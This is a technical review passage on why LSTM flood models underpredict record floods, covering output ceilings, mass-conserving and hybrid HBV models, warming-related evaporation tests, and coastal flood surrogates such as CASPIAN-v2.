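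Average scores do not show this failure. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates how little an NSE reveals about a model's physics, using a simple river model that lost 15% of its water to an unreported sink and still scored 0.93. The paper's benchmark has 37 tests. About half of them run a model at least twice on the same case with one thing changed, as Baste and colleagues did with rain. A pre-trained flood-forecasting LSTM failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it.

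### Why hydrologists expect the response to steepen

The share of a storm's rain that reaches the river, known as the runoff coefficient, normally grows with the size of the storm. Soil takes up the first part of the rain, but as the storm goes on, more of the catchment becomes saturated, and rain that falls there runs off. In a very simple catchment whose soil can hold 60 mm, a storm of 100 mm produces 40 mm of runoff and a storm of 150 mm produces 90 mm. The rain is 50% heavier, but the runoff more than doubles, and the runoff coefficient rises from 40% to 60%. A graph of flow against rain therefore gets steeper as the rain gets heavier, whereas the LSTM's graph gets flatter. The real graph stops getting steeper once the whole catchment is saturated, because each extra millimetre of rain then adds about a millimetre of runoff.

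The hybrid model's flow doesn't rise much faster than rainfall either. It grew by 48% for 43% more rain, because the model's stores release water in proportion to what they hold, which makes the response nearly linear. Its highest output was 144 mm/day, also below the 183 mm/day in the training data. The hybrid is a more plausible comparison than the LSTM, but nobody has measured the flow after these storms, so the experiment can't show that the hybrid's predictions are right.

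Baste and colleagues accept that real catchments can depart from the textbook curve. They cite a study in which only 18 to 44% of extreme yearly floods coincided with the heaviest rain, because soil moisture and snow also affect flooding. But the LSTM cannot output more than 73 mm/day, and the Chli Schliere has reached 183 mm/day. This is the strongest evidence against the LSTM, and it doesn't depend on any theory of runoff.

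### How the gates block the rain

The obvious explanation for the flattening is that the memory fills up. As c grows, tanh(c) approaches 1 and further rain makes no difference. To check this, Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated when the absolute value of tanh(c) was at least 0.9. These are Baste and colleagues' highest counts among the five copies, out of 64 units:

| Catchment | One-day storm, 50-year | One-day storm, 300-year | Three-day storm, 300-year |
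|---|---|---|---|
| Andermatt | 37 | 34 | 45 |
| Pollegio-Campagna | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| Magliaso-Ponte | 48 | 48 | 51 |

Many units were saturated, but never all of them, even with 1,000 mm of rain in a single day. Heavier one-day storms didn't increase the number of saturated units, which fell slightly at Andermatt. If saturation were the whole explanation, the unsaturated units should have kept responding as the rain increased.

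Rain can add to a unit's memory only through the product i × g, and both factors level off at 1. Once a storm has pushed i and g close to 1, tripling the rain barely changes the product. No single day can add more than 1 to the memory. A unit counts as saturated when its memory reaches about 1.47, so a unit that starts at zero needs more than one day to saturate. Three days is long enough, which fits the higher counts in the last column.

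Heavier rain can also close a gate. If training has given rain a negative weight in a unit's input gate, heavier rain pushes i towards 0 and less of the storm enters the cell state. The forget gate can close in the same way and drop what the unit held about the wet weeks before. Baste and colleagues examined the gates and found that most one-day design storms never reached the cell state, because the input gate filtered them out or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier memory. The LSTM can lose the extra rain because, unlike a real catchment, it doesn't have to conserve water.

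This also explains why the highest output was 60 mm/day, below the ceiling of 73. The output can reach the ceiling only when every unit is saturated in the direction that adds to the flow and has its output gate fully open. No storm in the experiment produced that combination.

### Larger networks and more rivers

A larger network should have a higher ceiling because more units add more terms to the sum of absolute weights. In a network with random weights, four times as many weights of the same typical size add up to about four times as much. Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM and network size* that the relationship is more complicated after training, which adjusts all the weights together to match the observed flows. A larger network can match those flows with smaller weights.

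Baste and colleagues tried four times as many units, and also added the 531 US catchments to the training data. All flows here are in mm/day:

| Units | Training data | Largest training flow | Ceiling | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 194 | 110 |

Each change helps, and the two together help more. But quadrupling the units on Swiss data raised the ceiling by only about two thirds and the highest output by a quarter. With both changes, the ceiling passed the largest Swiss flood, but the highest output stayed well below that flood and was little more than a third of the largest US one. The response to heavier storms still bent downwards. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of more data, because the combined networks also received fewer inputs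 (three weather variables instead of five, and 12 catchment attributes instead of 22).

The US data also added larger floods, but no heavier days of rain. The wettest day in the combined training data is still the Swiss maximum of 234 mm, so the 304 mm storm at Magliaso-Ponte was outside the training range for all four networks.

### Training that puts more weight on floods

The LSTM's design allows the final weights to grow during training until the ceiling is above every recorded flood. Baste and colleagues suspect that training does too little to push the weights that far. The 66 days above 73 mm/day make up about 0.01% of the Swiss training data. The network may also need to learn a different relationship between rain and flow for the largest floods, because water that usually seeps through the soil starts to run over the surface. Using units for this rare case leaves fewer for ordinary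 days.

Measurement errors add to the problem. Suppose five days have nearly identical recorded inputs, but the river reached 40 mm/day on four of them and 180 mm/day on the fifth, perhaps because the rain gauges missed the centre of a cloudburst. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, 68 mm/day, so even a network that has learned its task perfectly would underestimate the flood by more than half. The experiments can't show which of these causes matters most.

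One remedy is to change the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Baste and colleagues added a penalty for the single worst error:

loss = mean squared error + 0.2 × largest squared error

This raised the ceiling from 73 mm/day to 101 or 110 (the paper gives both figures), but the outputs barely changed. For the 300-year one-day storm, Baste and colleagues report an increase from 48 to 53 mm/day at Andermatt, from 43 to 44 at Pollegio-Campagna and from 60 to 63 at Magliaso-Ponte. The median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. As with importance weighting, fitting floods more closely reduced accuracy on ordinary days, and here the loss was large for a gain of only a few millimetres at the peak.

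### Other activation functions

Another approach is to replace the curves that flatten. The team replaced the tanh in the formula for h with softplus, which keeps rising as its input grows, but training became unstable. The flat ends of σ and tanh restrict the model's response to heavier rain, but they also keep the numbers inside an LSTM from growing without limit as it steps through 365 days.

The study also tested the sLSTM, a newer variant whose input and forget gates use exponentials in place of σ. An exponential doesn't flatten as its input grows, so the input gate should let more of a heavy storm's signal through. However, the sLSTM had a lower ceiling, 66 mm/day, and lower outputs for all three storms (40, 36 and 52 mm/day). Its median NSE was 0.78.

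The sLSTM's equations make this less surprising. To keep the exponentials under control, it divides the memory c by a running total n of the gate values:

c = f × c′ + i × z

n = f × n′ + i

h = o × c / n

Here z is the new content, which still comes from a tanh and lies between −1 and 1. The ratio c/n is a weighted average of all the z values so far, so it also lies between −1 and 1. Every h therefore has the same limits as before, and the same ceiling formula applies. An exponential gate can give the storm day nearly all the weight in that average, but the average still can't exceed 1.

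### Simulated floods as training data

If observed floods are too rare, developers can simulate more. *Integration of Generated Weather Data into LSTM Training* (Reis, Dolich and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test of this idea in North Rhine-Westphalia in western Germany. A weather generator, a statistical model that produces artificial but realistic weather, supplies 100 alternative versions of the past 70 years. HBV, the conventional model on which the Swiss hybrid was built, turns that weather into river flows, which the team adds to the observed data for training. Some of the artificial floods are larger than any on record. One aim of the project is to measure whether training on them raises the highest flow the LSTM can predict.

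They may well do so, since larger training flows require larger final weights. But the network would learn its response to the heaviest storms from HBV's simulations instead of river observations. In the Swiss study, HBV's response to increasing rain was also close to a straight line, so if a network copied it accurately, its response curve would no longer bend downwards but would still miss any real steepening.

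### How far the Swiss result extends

The design storms differ from real ones in two ways. The weather service's estimates apply at a rain gauge, whereas the models take the average rain over a catchment, which is normally lower in an extreme storm. Some of the artificial storms are therefore heavier than a whole catchment would plausibly receive. The team also changed only the rain. Temperature, sunshine and snow kept their recorded values, so the network may have received combinations that don't occur in nature, which could explain part of its weak response. The team placed the storms on days that were already very wet, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

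Neither weakness affects the ceiling, because it depends only on the model's weights. Results from real floods are also consistent with a ceiling. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak error of 59.4% for an hourly LSTM on floods above the 100-year level in the United States, and an error about a third lower for a hybrid model.

Jankowfsky, Kanneganti and colleagues (2025) at Moody's report a more favourable result in *Evaluation of LSTM Model for Stochastic Discharge Simulation*. Moody's insurance-modelling division needs very long series of simulated floods, so it has a commercial interest in a fast model that can produce them. The researchers trained an LSTM on data from more than 4,000 US gauges and ran it on artificial rain. At every gauge, the flows for extreme return periods far exceeded those in the historical period. They conclude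 that the model can extrapolate beyond its training data, and attribute this to the size and variety of the dataset.

This is compatible with a ceiling, because the ceiling is a single number for the whole network rather than a limit for each gauge. In a network with a ceiling of 110 mm/day, a lowland river that has never exceeded 10 could rise to 40, which is far outside its own history but well inside the range of the training data. The ceiling is more of a problem for small, steep catchments whose floods are already near the top of that range. The larger simulated flows may also be inaccurate, and there are no observations of such floods to check them against. The model's ordinary skill was moderate, with an NSE above 0.4 at 60% of the gauges.

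The Moody's team's second study, *Investigating the Upper Limit of ML-Based Stochastic Discharge Simulations* (Jankowfsky, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), examined the harder cases, gauges near the upper limit, using datasets of several thousand gauges. The limit depended strongly on the size of the training set and on how the developers scaled the flows. In the toy network, for example, increasing the standard deviation from 5 to 10 mm/day raises the ceiling from 16 to 29 mm/day with the same weights. Gauges on small tributaries were also important, because flow per unit of area tends to be highest in small catchments. The study reports that the right configuration can raise the limit to "reasonable physical limits", but gives no figure. *Investigating Factors Influencing Upper Bound Performance of ML-Based Streamflow Simulations* (Kumar, Jankowfsky and colleagues, 2026), from the same group,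 is more cautious and describes the ability of machine-learning models to predict extreme flows as still uncertain.

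## Whether built-in water accounting helps with record floods and warming

Conventional river models, unlike an ordinary LSTM, can't lose a storm's rain, because they follow the water balance:

ΔS = P − E − Q

A catchment's water balance over any period is P = E + Q + ΔS, where P is precipitation, E is evaporation (including the water that plants release), Q is the river's flow, and ΔS is the change in water held as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. Over several decades ΔS is small, so nearly all the water that doesn't evaporate reaches the river. Researchers have built this rule into neural networks in two ways. Both remove the fixed ceiling on predicted flow, but neither reliably predicts record floods. Under warming, the rule helps only if the model also predicts evaporation correctly.

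### An LSTM whose memory holds water

In a mass-conserving LSTM, each memory cell is a store of water in millimetres. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, give the daily update as

m = R × c′ + i × P

h = o × m

c = (1 − o) × m

The list c′ holds the water left in each store from the day before. The matrix R moves water between the stores, i divides the day's precipitation among them, and o is the share of each store that drains that day. The network sets all three from the weather, the catchment's attributes and the current contents of the stores. The shares in i add up to 1, and so do those in each column of R, so these steps can't create or destroy water. One store is a sink for evaporation and other losses. The river's flow is the total that drains from the other stores.

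Suppose a river store holds 30 mm, a loss store holds 10 mm, and R moves no water between them. If 50 mm of rain splits 60 to 40, the stores rise to 60 and 30 mm. If o is 0.5 for the river store and 0.1 for the loss store, 30 mm flows into the river, 3 mm evaporates and 57 mm stays in the stores. These add up to 90 mm, the same as the stored water plus the rain. The flow can't exceed that total, but the limit rises with every extra millimetre of rain.

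### A network that sets the parameters of a bucket model

In a hybrid model such as the Swiss one, a conventional model does the water accounting. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) gives the scheme in two lines:

θ = LSTM(x, A)

Q = HBV(θ, x)

The network receives the weather x and the catchment's attributes A, and returns the parameters θ. HBV, the conventional model, then computes the flow from the same weather, using stores that fill and drain like buckets. Training doesn't require known parameters, because the error in the flow passes back through HBV's equations and adjusts the network.

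Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* that this design can come close to an LSTM in ordinary conditions. Across 671 US catchments, their best version had a median NSE of 0.732, against 0.748 for an LSTM. The original HBV, with parameters set by a network, reached only 0.628. The best version runs 16 copies of HBV side by side and averages their flows. The network sets 13 parameters for each copy, two of which can change from day to day, and two more for the water's travel time to the gauge, for a total of 210.

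A single bucket shows why the output has no fixed ceiling. Let S′ be the water already in the bucket and k the share that drains each day:

Q = k × (S′ + P − E)

With 50 mm in the bucket, k = 0.3 and no evaporation, 100 mm of rain gives a flow of 45 mm, 300 mm gives 105 mm and 1,000 mm gives 315 mm. The network can't set k above 1, but the rain enters the formula without passing through a curve that flattens.

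Developers give each parameter a fixed range, and the network can only use values inside it. In HBV, the share of rain that passes through the soil to the lower buckets is (soil moisture / soil capacity)^β, where β is one of these parameters. When the soil is 80% full, this share is 41% for β = 4 and 80% for β = 1. If the lowest value allowed is 1, the model can't pass on more than 80% of the rain at that soil moisture, even in a storm where nearly all the rain runs off.

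### Tests that withhold the largest floods

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, designed the test that later studies adapted. For each of 498 US catchments, they estimated the 5-year flood from the record of yearly peaks. They trained models only on years whose peak was at or below that level, and tested them on years whose peak was above it. They left at least a year between training and test years, because each prediction uses 365 days of past weather. They compared an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM, the Sacramento model (a conceptual model they calibrated separately for each catchment) and the US government's National Water Model.

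Both neural networks did better than the two conventional models on the withheld years, where many hydrologists had expected them to do worst. They did better even though government staff had calibrated the National Water Model on 2009–2013, which overlaps the test years. The mass-conserving LSTM was less accurate than the standard one, although the two had scored about the same in ordinary test periods. The constraint therefore reduced accuracy most on large floods, where one might have expected it to help.

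Errors in the rainfall data are a likely reason. If gauges record 80 mm where 100 mm fell, an ordinary LSTM can learn to add the missing water. A mass-conserving LSTM can send surplus water to its loss store, but it cannot make up a shortfall.

Another limitation is that the test withholds floods that are large for their own catchment but not necessarily for the whole dataset. Because the networks train on all the catchments together, many of these floods can still be inside the range of the training data, as with the Moody's simulations. The test is a fair way to assess a model on a river that has had no big floods lately, but it provides weaker evidence about floods larger than any in the dataset.

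In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues repeated the test with Feng and colleagues' hybrid. They used 531 US catchments and the same 5-year threshold, which gave 9,489 years of data for training and 3,429 for testing. Over the whole test period, the median NSE was 0.75 for an LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV alone, which was calibrated separately for each catchment.

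The team then compared the models on 17,580 flood peaks. For peaks up to the 25-year level, the LSTM was slightly more accurate. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid had similar errors, differing by less than copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. At the 50-year level and above, the typical error was close to 60% for all three models.

The two models performed similarly on average, but their results differed by region. In the wet Pacific Northwest, the hybrid did better on floods above the 100-year level, several of which exceeded the LSTM's ceiling of 83.9 mm/day. The test exaggerates this advantage because withholding large floods from training lowers the ceiling. In the dry central United States, the LSTM did better. Intense rain there can run off the surface before it soaks in, whereas HBV sends all water through buckets that release it gradually.

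The hybrid still underestimated the very largest floods. In two of four example catchments, enough rain fell to account for the flood, but the buckets spread the water over too long a period. The parameter β had reached the end of its range, so the network couldn't speed up the response. In the other two, both in Oregon, the river carried more water than the recorded rain had supplied, either because the gauges missed some of the rain or because melting snow added water. A model that conserves water can't reproduce a flood whose rain is missing from its inputs, and HBV's snow store didn't release enough melt to make up the difference.

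Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found no strong evidence that either type extrapolates better, although the hybrid predicted higher peaks. Song, Sawadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events*, found that the hybrid was clearly better. On the same collection of US catchments, their updated version outperformed an LSTM on floods at or above the 5-year level, and its advantage grew with flood size. At the 50-year level and above, its median NSE was 0.06 higher and its peak error was smaller in 80% of events.

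### Why similar tests gave different verdicts

Chaopeng Shen, who co-wrote the papers by Feng and colleagues and by Song and colleagues, debated the difference with Acuña Espinoza between August and October 2024, in public comments on the draft of Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' paper. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain it.

One difference is the software. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues rebuilt the hybrid in their own code and checked that it matched the original on ordinary years, but this doesn't guarantee a match on withheld floods. When Shen's group ran its own code on the same split of years, the hybrid had smaller errors than the LSTM on the largest peaks.

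Results also depend on the version of the hybrid model. Song and colleagues got their stronger results with an updated hybrid, and they found that it was more sensitive than the LSTM to the choice of loss function. Letting more of the hybrid's parameters vary from day to day also improved its predictions of extremes. A comparison that uses an older hybrid with a less suitable loss function will therefore underestimate how well the approach can perform.

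The teams also withheld different years. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested on flood years scattered among the training years, so the network had trained on data from the same river shortly before and after most of the floods. Shen's group trained on 1995–2014 and tested on 1980–1995, which is harder and closer to real use, where every flood comes after the training data ends.

How results are reported can widen the gap further. Suppose one model's error is 3 percentage points smaller than another's in 80% of floods, while errors range from 10% to 90% across floods. The first model is clearly better in a flood-by-flood count, but plots of the two models' errors look almost identical.

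The hybrid's advantage is therefore plausible but modest, and it depends on details that have little to do with conserving water. Song and colleagues suggest that the water balance helps when combined with HBV's rule that buckets drain in proportion to the water they hold. Frame and colleagues' result also suggests that the balance isn't enough without a realistic rule for how fast water leaves.

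*Beyond Observed Extremes* (Guan, Shan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on Central Europe, reports more pessimistic results. It tested three conventional models, an LSTM and three hybrids in more than 400 catchments. The hybrids reverse the order used by Feng and colleagues. A conventional model runs first, and an LSTM receives its results along with the weather data. These hybrids had the smallest errors overall, but all the models tended to underestimate peaks, by more than 50% for unprecedented floods.

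When the LSTM is the last step in a hybrid, its output has the same ceiling as usual, however much water the conventional model supplies. The ceiling can't fully explain why the hybrids underestimated the floods, because the three conventional models have no such ceiling and underestimated them too. Guan and colleagues recommend trying hybrids in which the LSTM sets the conventional model's parameters, so their result isn't direct evidence against that design.

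### Hourly floods across the United States

The hybrids in these tests work in daily steps, which smooth out the peak of a flash flood. Yang and colleagues, whose team includes Shen and Song, built an hourly hybrid for more than 800,000 river reaches in the United States. A daily version of HBV runs for 351 days to set the starting amounts of water in the snow, soil and ground, and an hourly version then runs for 336 hours. A second set of equations calculates how the water moves down the river network, with waves that travel faster when the flow is high.

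The team also added a path for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it. HBV had no such path in Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' test. Together, the new path and faster drainage from saturated ground barely changed the median NSE (from 0.706 to 0.710) but reduced peak errors for floods of every return period. The largest gains were in small, dry catchments with sharp floods.

Yang and colleagues counted a flood as captured if the predicted peak was within 20% of the observed one and no more than three hours early or late. Among floods at or above the 50-year level, the hybrid captured 33% more than the current National Water Model and 159% more than an LSTM system that US forecasters can already run. The National Water Model captured about 95% more than the LSTM system. With looser limits of 30% and five hours, the hybrid's lead shrank to about 20% over the National Water Model and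 100% over the LSTM system.

The 159% is weak evidence about LSTMs in general, because this LSTM system performs poorly. On a smaller set of catchments where the team could compare more models, its median NSE was 0.457, while a research LSTM reached 0.726 and the hybrid 0.710. The research LSTM, which is the hourly LSTM discussed earlier, is a better comparison. On floods above the 100-year level, the hybrid beat it by about a third (34%) in peak error and had a median timing error of 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM.

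But the rainfall data differed in that last comparison. The hybrid, the National Water Model and the operational LSTM all used one national dataset, while the research LSTM's published predictions used another. More accurate rainfall data would reduce the peak error of almost any model, so the 34% combines the effects of the model and its inputs. Running both models on the same rainfall data would separate these effects.

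Yang and colleagues also split the data by date, training on 1991–2003 and testing on 2009–2018, and did not withhold large floods. Their results show that a hybrid can be the better tool for rare floods in the present climate, but not how it would perform on floods larger than any in its training data.

### What happens when the weather gets warmer

Warming affects floods through evaporation as well as rain, because more evaporation leaves the soil drier before a storm. A model that overestimates evaporation will therefore tend to underestimate future floods, even if it handles heavy rain correctly.

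Wi and Steinschneider (2022), in *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections*, tested models under warming by raising the temperatures in past weather records by up to 4°C and leaving precipitation unchanged. With the same precipitation and more evaporation, average flow should fall. An LSTM trained on 15 California catchments predicted an increase in some of them. Training it to reproduce both flow and a conventional model's outputs didn't correct the problem. Adding the Sacramento model's evaporation estimates as an input helped, but estimates from two other models didn't. An LSTM trained on more than 500 US catchments gave more realistic results.

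The 2022 study looked mainly at whether flow rose or fell. For their 2024 study, Wi and Steinschneider also checked how far it fell, using two formulas for potential evaporation, the amount that would evaporate if water were always available. The Hamon formula uses only temperature T and the length of the day, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also uses the energy that reaches the ground:

Hamon: PET ∝ day length × e(T) / (T + 273)

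Priestley–Taylor: PET ∝ net radiation × Δ / (Δ + γ)

Here e(T) is the vapour pressure at which air becomes saturated, Δ is the slope of e(T), and γ is nearly constant at about 0.066 kilopascals per degree. When the temperature rises from 15 to 19°C, the Hamon estimate increases by about 27%. The Priestley–Taylor estimate increases by only about 8% if net radiation stays the same, and by slightly more in practice because warming raises net radiation a little. The two formulas give similar results in today's climate because warm days are usually sunny. Hydrologists generally consider the energy-based Priestley–Taylor formula more realistic under warming.

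Wi and Steinschneider trained three conventional models, an LSTM and two mass-conserving LSTMs on catchments around the Great Lakes, once with each formula, and then raised the temperature by 4°C. With the Hamon formula, the models predicted median drops in average flow of 17 to 25%. With the energy-based formula, the conventional models predicted drops of only 6 to 9%, but the LSTM still predicted 20%. It had learned to use temperature as a stand-in for evaporation, so the smaller increase in potential evaporation made almost no difference to its predictions.

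Conserving mass didn't solve this. The ordinary mass-conserving LSTM also responded little to the change of formula. Its loss store can take any amount of water, and on many days it took two to five times as much as a satellite-based estimate of evaporation. Wi and Steinschneider therefore capped the loss:

Q = outflow from the river stores + max(0, L − PET)

L is the water that drains from the loss store, and any of it above potential evaporation goes back to the river. With this cap, the model's losses closely followed those of the conventional models under both formulas. In catchments outside its training data, the model still predicted present-day flow better than conventional models with parameters borrowed from a nearby catchment. The cap assumes that all lost water evaporates, which would be wrong where cities or farms divert much of a river.

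Training on more places didn't remove the problem either. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States, many of them much warmer than the Great Lakes, predicted about 25% less average flow when Wi and Steinschneider applied the same warming to 29 Great Lakes catchments. The model's inputs don't include potential evaporation, but they do include temperature, sunlight and humidity, from which it could in principle estimate potential evaporation.

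To find the cause, they compared pairs of catchments with nearly equal precipitation. A catchment 4°C warmer than its pair had about 20% less flow and 20% more potential evaporation, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. Warming the same catchment by 4°C without extra sunlight raises potential evaporation by only about 11.5%. The flow loss predicted by the national LSTM is close to the difference between warm and cool catchments, which suggests that the model's response to temperature includes the effect of sunlight. Each input may lie within its training range, but warmer weather without more sunlight is a new combination.

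The conventional models' loss of 6 to 9% is a theoretical benchmark, because nobody has observed these rivers in a climate 4°C warmer. Wi and Steinschneider also note that changing only the temperature breaks natural links between the inputs, which puts networks at a disadvantage. The results for high flows are harder to judge. The conventional models predicted larger decreases in the top 2% of flows than the Great Lakes networks did, and the national LSTM was closer to the conventional models.

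The test didn't include a hybrid like Feng and colleagues'. Such a hybrid takes potential evaporation as an input, so its response to warming depends partly on the formula its developers choose to calculate it. Yang and colleagues use Penman–Monteith, another energy-based formula. But the network inside a hybrid also receives temperature, and it could shift HBV's parameters unrealistically when the weather is warmer than in training.

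### The case for a continental LSTM

Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, recommend LSTMs for climate studies. They compared six models on 148 catchments in north-eastern North America: four conventional models, a regional LSTM trained on those catchments, and a continental LSTM trained on those catchments and 1,000 others, most of them in warmer places. For 2008–2012, a period none of the models was trained on, the median NSE was 0.76 for the continental LSTM, about 0.71 for the regional LSTM and 0.63 for the best conventional model.

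Their main argument is that the continental LSTM has already learned from catchments as warm as the north-east will be at the end of the century. It can therefore interpolate where a conventional model calibrated on a single cold catchment has to extrapolate. They supported the argument with two checks.

The first was how strongly average flow responds to precipitation. A 20% increase in precipitation raised average flow by 31.1% in the continental LSTM and by 33.1 to 35.5% in the three best conventional models, or about 1.55% and 1.65 to 1.77% for each 1% increase in precipitation. An earlier study of observed flows found that three quarters of the region's catchments were below 1.5%, so all the models seem too sensitive, the LSTM least so. This is reasonable evidence about average flow but poor evidence about floods, because an LSTM whose predictions level off at high flows would also appear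 less sensitive.

For the second check, Martel and colleagues ran the models on projections from 22 climate models under very high emissions. For each catchment and projection, they picked the 10 of the 1,000 extra catchments whose present climate best matched the projected one. They then compared the predicted seasonal pattern of flow with today's pattern on those 10 rivers. The continental LSTM's predictions were closest on average, by a small but consistent margin.

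This check favours the continental LSTM, because the 1,000 catchments are part of its training data. It could also give a good score to a model that makes the error Wi and Steinschneider found. The matching used temperature, precipitation and catchment area but not sunlight, so a warm southern river's flow reflects its sunnier climate as well as its temperature. A network that attributes the effect of sunlight to temperature would match that river well but could still overestimate how much a northern river dries out as it warms. The continental LSTM receives only temperature, rain and snow, so it has no sunlight data to help separate the two effects.

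The conventional models in this study were also a weak benchmark on this point, because all four estimate potential evaporation mainly from temperature. In Wi and Steinschneider's test, that kind of formula made conventional models lose two to three times as much water. An LSTM can therefore outperform these four models and still lose too much water. Martel and colleagues didn't test a hybrid, a mass-conserving LSTM or a conventional model with an energy-based formula.

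### What would decide between them

A fairer comparison would give all the models the same inputs, including sunlight, and would include a hybrid and the LSTM with capped losses. Martel and colleagues' matching test would also be more convincing if no model had been trained on the matched rivers and if those rivers resembled the future catchment in sunlight as well as temperature.

Researchers could also train each model on the past weather and river flow of a climate simulation, then test it on the same simulation's future, where the flow is known. Temperature, radiation, humidity and rain would change together, which avoids the main objection to adding 4°C by hand. The most accurate model might just be the one that best reproduces the simulator's treatment of evaporation, so the result would need to hold across several simulators.

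Records from real rivers provide a weaker check, because they cover much less than 4°C of warming. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) found that hybrids and LSTMs predicted decades-long trends in average and high flows about equally well in randomly withheld catchments, which doesn't favour either type for floods. Hybrids did worse on low flows. *Improving Operational Extreme Flood Forecasting and Climate Change Impact Assessment* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes hybrids as robust for long-term climate studies.

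To be useful for flood planning, any of these tests would have to cover peak flows as well as average flow. Martel and colleagues included the average yearly maximum but left out larger extremes, because the models reproduce them less reliably even in today's climate. They recommend the continental LSTM for climate studies in general, but say conventional models may still be better for rare floods.

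## Coastal flood surrogates under higher seas and on other coasts

River models take rainfall as an input, even if they respond too weakly to heavier rain. Some coastal surrogates don't take sea level as an input, and others were trained on only two or three sea levels. Developers can adapt such a surrogate to a higher sea level or another coast with a few simulator runs for the new setting. Tests on Abu Dhabi and San Francisco Bay don't show that a surrogate can map floods accurately at a sea level for which it had no simulator runs.

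### Training a coastal surrogate

Hassan and colleagues trained CASPIAN-v2 on runs of Delft3D, a physics-based simulator of coastal water. Each run has its own layout of seawalls on the 17 segments of the Abu Dhabi shoreline or the 30 segments of San Francisco Bay. Water can't pass through or over the walls. Each run covers three months, and from its hourly results the team kept the highest water level at each location. The network predicts this peak level, with zero for land that stays dry.

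Walls also change flooding far from the land they protect, because the water they keep out goes elsewhere. Hassan and colleagues cite work suggesting that walls along parts of San Francisco Bay could raise water levels there by up to a metre. A planner therefore can't predict flooding from a contour map alone, and the surrogate has to learn how distant segments of shore affect one another.

The two sets of simulations model different kinds of flood. The Abu Dhabi runs include the Shamal, a north-westerly wind that can blow at about 20 metres per second for three to five days, and a second simulator adds the waves the wind raises. San Francisco Bay is sheltered, so its runs include tides and ordinary river inflow but no waves.

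CASPIAN-v2 takes a map of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and a single number for sea-level rise. Each cell shows whether the nearest shoreline segment has a wall. The map doesn't show ground elevation, so the network has to learn from the training floods which places lie low, and what it learns is of no use on another coast. The second half of the network, which builds the flood map, uses the sea-level number to help set multipliers that strengthen or weaken the patterns extracted from the wall layout.

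The simulator is too slow to run more than a tiny share of the possible layouts, so Hassan and colleagues trained on 96 of the 131,072 for Abu Dhabi and 225 of the more than a billion for San Francisco Bay. They turned these into about 4,500 training maps by blanking out small squares near the shoreline. The altered copies make the network less dependent on any one segment, but they add no new sea levels.

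### What the test of new sea levels measured

| Coast | Sea-level rise | Simulated layouts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | 0.5 m | 142 | Main training and testing |
| San Francisco Bay | 1.0 m | 285 | Main training and testing |
| San Francisco Bay | 0.5 m | 32 | Fine-tuning and testing |
| San Francisco Bay | 1.5 m | 32 | Fine-tuning and testing |

On new wall layouts at the sea levels used in the main training, CASPIAN-v2's average absolute error was 5.9 centimetres for Abu Dhabi and 3.2 for San Francisco Bay. It also did well on a separate set of layouts the team chose for their difficulty, such as one with a wall along one whole side of the Bay and none on the other.

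For each of the two new sea levels, the team fine-tuned the model on 24 layouts and tested it on six others. The average error was 6.3 centimetres at 0.5 metres of sea-level rise, about twice the error at 1.0 metre, and 10.1 centimetres at 1.5 metres, about three times the error at 1.0 metre. The RMSE was 21 centimetres at 1.0 metre, 30 at 0.5 metres and 46 at 1.5 metres.

This test required only interpolation between wall layouts, although Hassan and colleagues describe the result as strong generalisation across sea levels. Both new levels are outside the range of the main San Francisco runs, which all use 1.0 metre. But the network had trained on runs at each new level before it was tested there, so it only had to predict floods for the missing wall layouts. This is fairly easy because each of the 30 layouts has a wall on one segment and leaves the other 29 open, so the floods should be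 much alike.

Existing San Francisco simulations could be used to test how well the network extrapolates and interpolates between sea levels. An extrapolation test would train the network on the runs at 0.5 and 1.0 metres and have it predict the flood at 1.5 metres. An interpolation test would leave out the 1.0-metre runs instead and have the network predict the flood at that level.

Fine-tuning can also degrade what a network has already learned. To limit this, the team mixed the new runs with older ones, which made up 70% of the data at the start and 30% at the end. On the difficult Abu Dhabi layouts, large errors then became rarer and the average error fell from 7.9 to 5.7 centimetres, but smaller errors spread, and the share of locations with an error above 10 centimetres rose from 5.5% to 17.9%. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the older runs in the mix came from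 this same set of difficult layouts.

The number of new runs matters because each one is slow. A San Francisco run takes 3.5 to 6 hours, so 24 in sequence take about four to six days. An Abu Dhabi run takes about three days, so 24 would take about ten weeks. Hassan and colleagues say that a new coast would still need its own set of simulations, and suggest few-shot transfer as a way to make that set smaller.

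### Surge models for future climates

A storm-surge surrogate faces a different shift, in its main inputs of wind and air pressure, because a changing climate alters how often strong storms occur and where they go. In *A Deep Learning Framework for Extreme Storm Surge Modeling*, Longo, Ficchì and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce the Global Tide and Surge Model, a physical simulator. They took their training data from reconstructions of past weather and high-resolution climate projections.

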